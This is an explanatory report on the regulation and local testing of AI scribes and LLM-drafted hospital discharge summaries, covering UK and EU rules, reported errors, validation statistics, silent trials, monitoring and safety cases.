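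NHS England also runs a supplier registry, which opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to its *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). By 8 October it had 30. Suppliers certify themselves. *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, also from NHS England, describes the central check as a "preliminary" one for completeness, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026) leaves all assurance to the local organisation. A listing therefore shows only that the documents exist. A small practice may have nobody who can judge them, and *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports that clinicians who want to verify a product's regulatory status lack support.

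### The reports of wrong drugs and diagnoses

At the end of August 2026, newspapers reported a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several cases. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage, but an AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had a disease they did not have. Another scribe replaced a drug with one of a similar name. A third recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

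These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), published on 16 July, draws mainly on a representative poll of 4,039 adults about their attitudes and a survey open to anyone, which 44 people answered. Some local branches also supplied cases. Healthwatch England's *Full Public Committee Papers* (2026) add that 30 of the 44 had had an appointment with a scribe and that "a small number" found errors. People who have found a mistake are more likely to answer such a survey, and patients who never read their notes can't report mistakes in them.

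The Next Web also reports that 27 scribes are in use in England and that none has device status. Neither Healthwatch's article nor its committee slides contain the figure of 27. It could plausibly be a count of registered suppliers, which rose from 19 to 30 during the year. But a registered product may have no users, and the GPs surveyed by Derksen and colleagues named 34 products.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* confirms that, until July, the registry accepted only suppliers with class I registration. At least some of the AI scribes in use were therefore registered devices. But manufacturers had assessed class I products themselves, so registration did not show that anyone independent had tested their accuracy.

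The poll is better evidence about consent. Of about 2,800 people with a recent appointment, 89% were not aware of a scribe being used, though most of their appointments may not have involved one. Among all those polled, 81% wanted the clinician to ask permission before using a scribe. NHS staff currently have to tell patients about the scribe but do not need their explicit consent, because the tool supports the patient's direct care.

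### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation, one of two relevant EU laws, has applied since May 2021. As in British law, whether it covers a product depends on the product's intended purpose, but it puts software in higher classes than British law does. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Software in any of these classes needs a certificate from an independent body. Some older devices have until December 2027 or December 2028 to comply, but only if they were lawfully on sale under the previous rules, which excludes AI scribes launched since ChatGPT.

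Under EU rules, software that only stores, transmits or searches records is not a medical device. A language model that writes summaries does more than this, so the supplier has to consider whether the summary has a medical purpose. Whether a plain chart summary has one is less settled in the EU than in Britain, where the MHRA has published an example for letters drafted from the record. EU device rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so a supplier can face two sets of classification rules within the United Kingdom.

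The second law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It classes an AI system as "high-risk" if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a certificate from an independent body. A scribe that suggests diagnoses would normally qualify, but one that only transcribes would not. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and declare the system's accuracy.

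These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The Act as passed set the date at 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving companies that build products on a model technical information about its abilities and limits. A scribe company in Europe can therefore ask for this information, but the Act does not entitle a hospital that buys the scribe to it.

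### Light rules or strict ones?

The argument for light rules starts with the time scribes save. In *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*, Hassey and Gooch (2026) report that in an NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters, direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5% and appointments became 8.2% shorter. If certification delayed scribes by a year, patients would lose that time. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomes the clarity of the British guidance in its statement *Ambient voice technology regulation*.

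Supporters can also point out that writing notes is clerical work, that doctors' own notes contain errors which no device regulator checks, and that a clinician signs the result. Strict rules might keep worse software in use, because a supplier that must recertify its product after a major change may delay moving to a newer model that hallucinates less.

Hassey and Gooch accept that scribes save time but doubt that this is the right measure, since doctors do some of their thinking while writing the note. The Royal College of Physicians objects to treating summarising as clerical work, because it involves judging what is important enough to include, and the next doctor may base a diagnosis on the result. The college also warns that similar products may face different rules because of how their makers market them. In its own examples, the MHRA treats two scribes with identical functions differently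 if one is advertised as improving diagnosis.

A rule based on intended purpose is harder to apply to general-purpose models than to conventional devices, which do what their makers built them to do. A model that drafts notes can also suggest a diagnosis if someone asks, and NHS England warns that users may get such output without meaning to. Some GPs in the survey by Derksen and colleagues already used their scribes for help with clinical decisions. Suppliers can block some of these requests, but the legal requirements depend mainly on the purpose they state.

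The weakest part of the case for light rules is its reliance on clinicians to sign off on drafts, because they often miss errors in them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a similar objection from doctors and patient advocates, who say the British decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

Making every AI scribe a class I device would not provide independent evidence of accuracy, since manufacturers would still assess their own products. The main gain would come after the sale, because device manufacturers must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, while makers of non-device scribes have no such duty under device law. Independent evidence would require either putting scribes in class IIa or having the health service demand a separate test of every supplier. The separate test seems more proportionate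 for products that only draft notes, because it could measure omissions and wrong doses without putting each update through full certification.

British policy may still change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its advice to the government on 10 September, and the government has yet to respond. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants regulation to follow a product throughout its life, because AI products change quickly and perform differently in different settings. England's health safety investigator also announced an investigation on 6 August, according to Mills & Reeve. For now, a British hospital that buys a scribe for notes and letters must itself produce most of the evidence about the scribe's accuracy.

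## How should a hospital test a system on its own records?

A hospital should first run the system on several hundred of its own past cases and have clinicians check the output against the records. If the results meet standards the hospital set beforehand, the system can run on current patients without anyone using the output, and then be used on a few wards. Several hospitals have published parts of such a validation, but their samples are usually too small to rule out rare, severe errors.

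Suppose a hospital that discharges 100,000 patients a year wants to use a general-purpose model, guided only by prompts, to draft discharge summaries.

### State the use and the possible harms

The hospital should begin by writing down exactly what the tool will do. In this example, it drafts the account of the stay and the follow-up plan for adults on medical and surgical wards. It works from the notes of that stay, and the discharging doctor edits the draft. A good test result in adults would not justify using the tool for children.

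Reviewers can then use example cases to decide which errors count as severe, meaning that they could plausibly cause death or lasting harm if nobody corrected them. Suppose doctors stop a patient's apixaban, a drug that prevents clots, for two weeks because he has a bleeding stomach ulcer. If the summary for his family doctor includes an instruction to continue apixaban, the error could cause a fatal bleed. Leaving out the restart date could lead to a stroke.

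The hospital also has to decide which documents the model receives, and that selection is part of what it is testing. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, watched which documents resident doctors opened when writing summaries. The researchers later excluded some nursing notes, which made the input cleaner but removed any facts recorded only in those notes.

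A tool with one fixed task is much easier to test than a chat window. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford built so that staff could use general-purpose models inside the record. For each fixed task, the team made a test set with answers that clinicians had checked. They could not do this for the chat window because they did not know what users would ask. After its release, they sorted the logged questions into 849 groups of medical tasks, the most common being writing summaries.

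### Choose the records

The hospital should test the system on a random sample of recent discharges that nobody used to write the prompt. It can include extra patients from groups whose cases are likely to be difficult, such as those with long stays, many medicines or an interpreter, but it must then weight the results by each group's share of discharges. Suppose long stays are 10% of discharges but half of the sample, and the system makes errors in 12% of long stays and 4% of others. The raw average is 8%, but the rate for the whole hospital is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%.

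At Imperial, four resident doctors picked 52 patients they had treated. The researchers used 43 to develop a GPT-4 prompt, which came to include four worked examples, and kept nine for the final test. Keeping those nine apart was good practice, but the doctors chose the patients by hand, so the results can't be used to estimate GPT-4's error rate at the hospital. The UCSF comparison in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* used a random sample, but only of stays lasting three to six days.

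In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's tool on a much larger sample at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The tool ran on GPT-4o with a prompt that Epic does not disclose. The sample came from one week in April 2025, when 1,065 patients went home. Only 300 of them had a finished letter from a doctor, and the researchers excluded eight of those, six because the tool had failed to produce a summary.

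A hospital should count such failures instead of excluding them. Six in 300 is 2%, or 2,000 patients a year in the example. At Imperial, the model's standard content filter caused a different kind of failure by blocking prompts with language it classed as violent, so the hospital had to change the filter's settings.

### Build the answer key and review blind

The answer key should come from the source documents, because the doctor's discharge summary may contain errors. A clinician who has seen neither the doctor's summary nor the system's reads the notes and lists the facts the next doctor needs. For the patient with the ulcer, these include the bleed, the stopped apixaban and the date to restart it. Some facts will not be in the notes. For three of Imperial's nine test cases, the reviewer would have needed to ask the team that treated the patient.

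Two other clinicians then separately check the tool's draft and the doctor's summary against the key and the notes, without knowing who wrote which. A third settles disagreements. Removing distinctive headings helps to hide the author, but length can still reveal it. In Groningen, the doctors' summaries averaged 204 words and the tool's averaged 124.

The hospital should report how well the reviewers agreed before they settled their differences. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

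κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues report that three physicians had a kappa of 0.58 when they classified errors in notes from simulated rounds. Two reviewers would have this kappa if they agreed on 80% of items and chance alone would produce 52% agreement (0.28 / 0.48 = 0.58). Most statisticians would call that moderate agreement, so when only one reviewer checks each case, as at Imperial, another reviewer could easily have reached a different count.

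Reviewers also need the patient record, because without it they cannot tell a plausible invention from a fact. Groningen's eight reviewers, two for each pair of summaries, identified no hallucinations in 292 AI summaries, but they did not have the records. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also read summaries without seeing the hospital's notes. The test is therefore a realistic measure of whether readers trust a summary, but it does not measure whether the summary is true.

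Reviewers should grade each error by the harm it could do if it reached the next doctor, using the same scale for both authors. Verma and colleagues adapted a harm scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

### How many summaries are enough?

Severe errors are rare, so a test may find none. Suppose the true rate of summaries with a severe error is p. The chance of finding none in n randomly chosen summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

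(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 summaries contain no severe error, the true rate could still be about 1%. The table applies the same formula to a hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year:

| Summaries checked, with no severe error | 95% upper limit | Severe errors a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 28,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
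| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

These are upper limits for drafts. The true number could be far lower, and doctors would correct some of the errors before signing. But a system that made no severe errors in a test of 300 summaries could still make almost three a day, and few hospitals would consider that safe enough without further checks.

The limit also assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they notice only two thirds, finding none in 300 summaries gives an upper limit of about 1.5%. The limit is higher for individual wards because each has fewer summaries. If the 300 come equally from ten wards, each ward has 30, and the upper limit for a ward where reviewers find no severe errors is 9.5%, even if they notice every one.

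A hospital needs fewer cases to measure common errors than rare ones. If 30% of 300 summaries have an omission, the true rate is probably between 25% and 35%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

### Fix the pass marks in advance

The hospital should write down its pass marks before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a tool that staff already like. The marks for the example might look like this:

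| What reviewers measure | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|
| Drafts with a severe error | None in 300 |
| Drafts with an important omission | At most five percentage points more than in doctors' summaries |
| Drafts that both reviewers would refuse to sign | At most 2% |
| Stays for which the tool produces no draft | At most 1%, always with a warning to the doctor |

Requiring 300 summaries with no severe errors can also reject a good tool. A tool with a true severe error rate of 0.3% has only a 41% chance of passing. Allowing one severe error in about 475 summaries gives the same upper limit of 1% and raises that chance to 58%. The hospital has to choose the rule beforehand. If it starts with 300 summaries, finds an error and then adds more until the tool passes, the limit no longer holds.

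Doctors might fail the first mark too, as the UCSF physicians would have with five such errors in 100 narratives. Requiring the tool to be no worse than doctors therefore seems fairer, but this takes a very large test. A hospital would need about 2,300 summaries from the tool and 2,300 from doctors to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a severe error rate of 2% from one of 1%.

An average score is a poor pass mark because it can hide a small number of bad summaries. In Groningen, the AI tool's summaries and the doctors' had the same median score, 14 out of 15, and the difference between them was well within the range the researchers had defined in advance as equivalent. But both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3% of the tool's. They both rejected nine of the tool's summaries (3.1%) and none of the doctors'. At the example hospital, 3.1% would be 3,100 summaries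 a year. Twenty of the tool's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of these did not properly describe what had happened during the stay.

The question and its answer options also have to stay the same between rounds. Imperial asked reviewers whether they would sign each summary. They refused to sign 47% in the first round, 18% in the second and one of nine in the final test. But in the second round the researchers changed the prompt and the input and added the answer "yes, with minor changes", so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. With only nine summaries in the final test, the true refusal rate could be from 2% to 43%. Carenzo and colleagues themselves call for a larger test.

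### Run silently, then release in stages

In a silent trial, the tool drafts summaries for current patients, but the doctors treating them don't see the drafts. This can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. For example, an old record may include a test result that arrived after the patient went home, which wouldn't be available to a tool drafting the summary before then. The example hospital would collect about 3,800 drafts in two weeks and could review a random sample. The reviewers also need a way to alert the ward if they notice a patient in danger.

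*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) reports a silent trial in Singapore. The chatbot ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and answered questions about care before and after surgery from 35 hospital protocols, a different task from a summary tool's. Of its 240 answers, 232 (96.7%) were correct. After a small change to one protocol, 235 (97.9%) were correct, which the researchers found significantly above their 95% benchmark. However, the 240 answers seem to come from 80 cases with three attempts each. Repeated answers to one case tend to be right or wrong together, so the result is less certain than one from 240 separate cases.

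After a silent trial, the hospital can release the tool on one or two wards and count errors in both the drafts and the signed summaries. Comparing the two counts shows how many errors its own doctors catch. The hospital should decide beforehand what would stop the release, such as a severe error that reaches a patient.

Stanford released ChatEHR's chat window in stages. Fifteen people began using it in January 2025, and about 150 had tried it by June. In September, Stanford opened it to all of its roughly 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, and asked them to watch a training video first. Within about three months, 1,075 had watched it and become users.

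Shah and colleagues used software adapted from VeriFact to check summaries from both periods. In July, 447 summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims each. After the wider release, 719 summaries averaged 2.33, of which 0.73 were hallucinations and 1.60 contradicted the record. The error rate stayed about the same as use grew. Common mistakes included putting events in the wrong order, confusing numbers and attributing actions to the wrong person. These counts don't include omissions or grade the harm, so they aren't enough to judge whether the release was safe.

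Small pilots can also keep a hospital from releasing a bad tool. Before building the chat window, Stanford tested automatically drafted shift summaries for nurses and found only one in eight usable.

A pilot should measure time from computer logs as well as surveys. Physicians who tried Stanford's discharge summary tool thought it saved them more than ten minutes per summary. The logs showed a saving of at most three minutes, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026).

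Some institutions launch a system everywhere at once instead of in stages. In *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, Wright, Nall and colleagues (2026) examined whether an academic health system could do this with an AI scribe. Such a launch spares staff a long period with two ways of working, but it exposes every clinic to any fault on the first day and leaves no clinics without the scribe for comparison.

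### Monitor the tool and retest it

After release, someone should review a random sample of drafts every month. User reports are not enough, since only about 5% of ChatEHR's users give feedback. Suppose the rate of drafts with a severe error jumps to 2% after an unannounced change. A monthly sample of 50 drafts has a 64% chance of including at least one with a severe error in the first month, and an 87% chance within two months. If the rate is 0.1%, however, the monthly chance is only 5%, so the hospital also needs incident reports and complaints.

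Good logs make sampling easier. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, Duke University's tool for questions about a patient's record. Scout logs each task with one user, one patient, one response and its citations. The researchers did not reassess accuracy or study patient outcomes during the wider release, so the study's adoption figures are not evidence of safety.

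Software can extend the monitoring to far more documents. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (2026) trained models on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded, then used them to grade 107,000. The models' F1 scores ranged from 87% to 95%. That is probably accurate enough to track quality over time, but it doesn't show that the models would catch a rare, severe error. Language models used as judges also miss many omissions, so clinicians should keep reviewing a sample.

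The hospital should repeat its test whenever the supplier changes the model or the prompt, or a new record system changes the input. Stanford reruns the test set for each fixed task when a developer updates or withdraws the model used for that task. The team also periodically extracts some of the same patients' data again, which can reveal that the record system has started to supply different information.

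A new model can change the results considerably. Verma and colleagues used the same prompt with two versions of Claude on five simulated intensive care cases, and accuracy rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 80% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another model that had performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet became unavailable during the study. An upgrade may fix some errors and introduce others, so the hospital should compare the two versions case by case. It should also add new cases to the test set, because staff who keep adjusting a prompt on the same cases will eventually have one that works better on those cases than on new ones.

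Replacing the whole product requires a new test. Stanford switched off its own discharge summary tool in April 2026, before its record supplier introduced a similar one. The pilot's safety results apply only to the old tool. Stanford's researchers plan to develop a system for evaluating suppliers' tools.

### What trials of AI scribes have measured

Randomised trials can show whether a tool causes a change, because they assign the tool at random. Few have tested AI scribes, and those have focused on doctors' time and well-being. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* that covered 52 studies. Only four were randomised trials, and formal checks of accuracy were rare.

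Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two commercial AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Only Nabla clearly reduced the time physicians spent on each note. Both scribes improved scores on a well-being questionnaire, and DAX also reduced reported workload, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. Xi (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* that both products still made clinically significant inaccuracies.

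The physicians reported these inaccuracies in a survey, and nobody audited the notes. The trial therefore can't show how many errors the physicians missed, or whether signed notes were more accurate with a scribe than without one. Answering these questions would require recording visits in all three groups, with the patients' consent, and having blinded reviewers compare a random sample of notes with the recordings.

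Larger studies without randomisation have similar gaps. One multisite study found that clinicians with scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time and saw about one more patient every two weeks. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* analysed 10,344 emergency visits, 18% of them with a scribe, and found a saving of 73 seconds per visit after adjusting for differences among patients and among doctors. A meta-analysis cited in *Beyond Time Saved* found a moderate reduction in documentation work, but the underlying studies were generally of low quality.

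Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) describes a September 2026 hospital study that compared several sites before and after they introduced a scribe. The study measured documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients, and found that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. In a before-and-after study, however, a hospital can mistake the effects of new staff or a change in the record system for an effect of the scribe.

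### The safety case and reporting guidelines

NHS standards require the supplier and the hospital each to produce a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management, oversees the work and approves the safety case.

The core of the safety case is the hazard log. One entry for the discharge summary tool might read:

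- **Hazard:** the summary does not mention that doctors stopped apixaban.
- **Possible causes:** the software did not select the note, or the model left the fact out.
- **Possible harm:** the family doctor restarts the drug too early, and the patient bleeds.
- **Controls:** the software displays all medicine changes beside the draft, and the doctor must confirm them.
- **Evidence:** the results of the local test, the silent trial and monthly reviews.

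The team rates the severity and likelihood of the harm, each on five levels, and combines them into a risk score from 1 to 5. It must reduce the highest risks before the tool goes live, and can accept a moderate one only with a good reason. The ratings often depend on judgement, so the safety case needs good evidence behind them. For example, finding no severe errors in 300 summaries isn't enough to claim a rate of one in 10,000.

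EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reports that NHS England's AI discharge summary tool, a class I medical device, is live at two London trusts. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs want more evidence of its safety before it is used more widely, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*. If the trusts published error counts with their safety cases, other hospitals could judge that evidence themselves.

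Reporting guidelines have a different purpose. They list what researchers should describe so that readers can judge a study:

- DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients.
- TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in health care, including details such as the model version and the prompts.
- CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials of AI.
- MEDAI-LLM-SUMM covers medical summaries.
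- REDI-ADS, proposed in the review that Yesil describes, covers AI scribes. Its first tier concerns technical tests and definitions of errors before use, and its second concerns workflow, consent and long-term monitoring.

Hospitals can use these lists to plan a test or to question a supplier, but following one does not make a test rigorous. The Groningen study followed DECIDE-AI, but its reviewers could not see the patients' records.

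### Can a small hospital afford this?

A full test takes a lot of staff time. Imperial's reviewers spent about ten minutes on each case. At that rate, two reviewers would need a combined 200 hours to check 300 drafts and the 300 matching doctors' summaries, plus the time to write the answer key. Checking every statement as thoroughly as the VeriFact clinicians did could take more than an hour per summary, or over 1,200 hours for both reviewers. A hospital with 50 beds cannot spare that much time, and it may have nobody who can run a silent trial.

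Hospitals that use the same version of the same product could share the work. If ten of them each reviewed 300 summaries and found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate for the group would be about 0.1%. They could share review forms, instructions and counts without exchanging patient records. A regional health authority or the supplier could pay, provided that independent clinicians reviewed the summaries.

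However, pooled results can hide a fault at one site. Suppose ten hospitals each review 30 summaries, and a broken data feed at one of them causes severe errors in 5% of its summaries, while the other nine have none. There is a 21% chance that the 30 summaries reviewed at the affected hospital contain no severe errors, and the group would then report none in all 300. A shared test therefore can't completely replace a local one.

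A small hospital could therefore rely on a shared test for rare errors and check 30 to 50 of its own cases for large local faults. Checking 30 cases gives a 96% chance of finding a problem that affects one summary in ten. The 30 cases would take two reviewers about ten hours at Imperial's speed, if they checked only the tool's drafts. The hospital would still have to monitor the tool after release and repeat the small test after each change.
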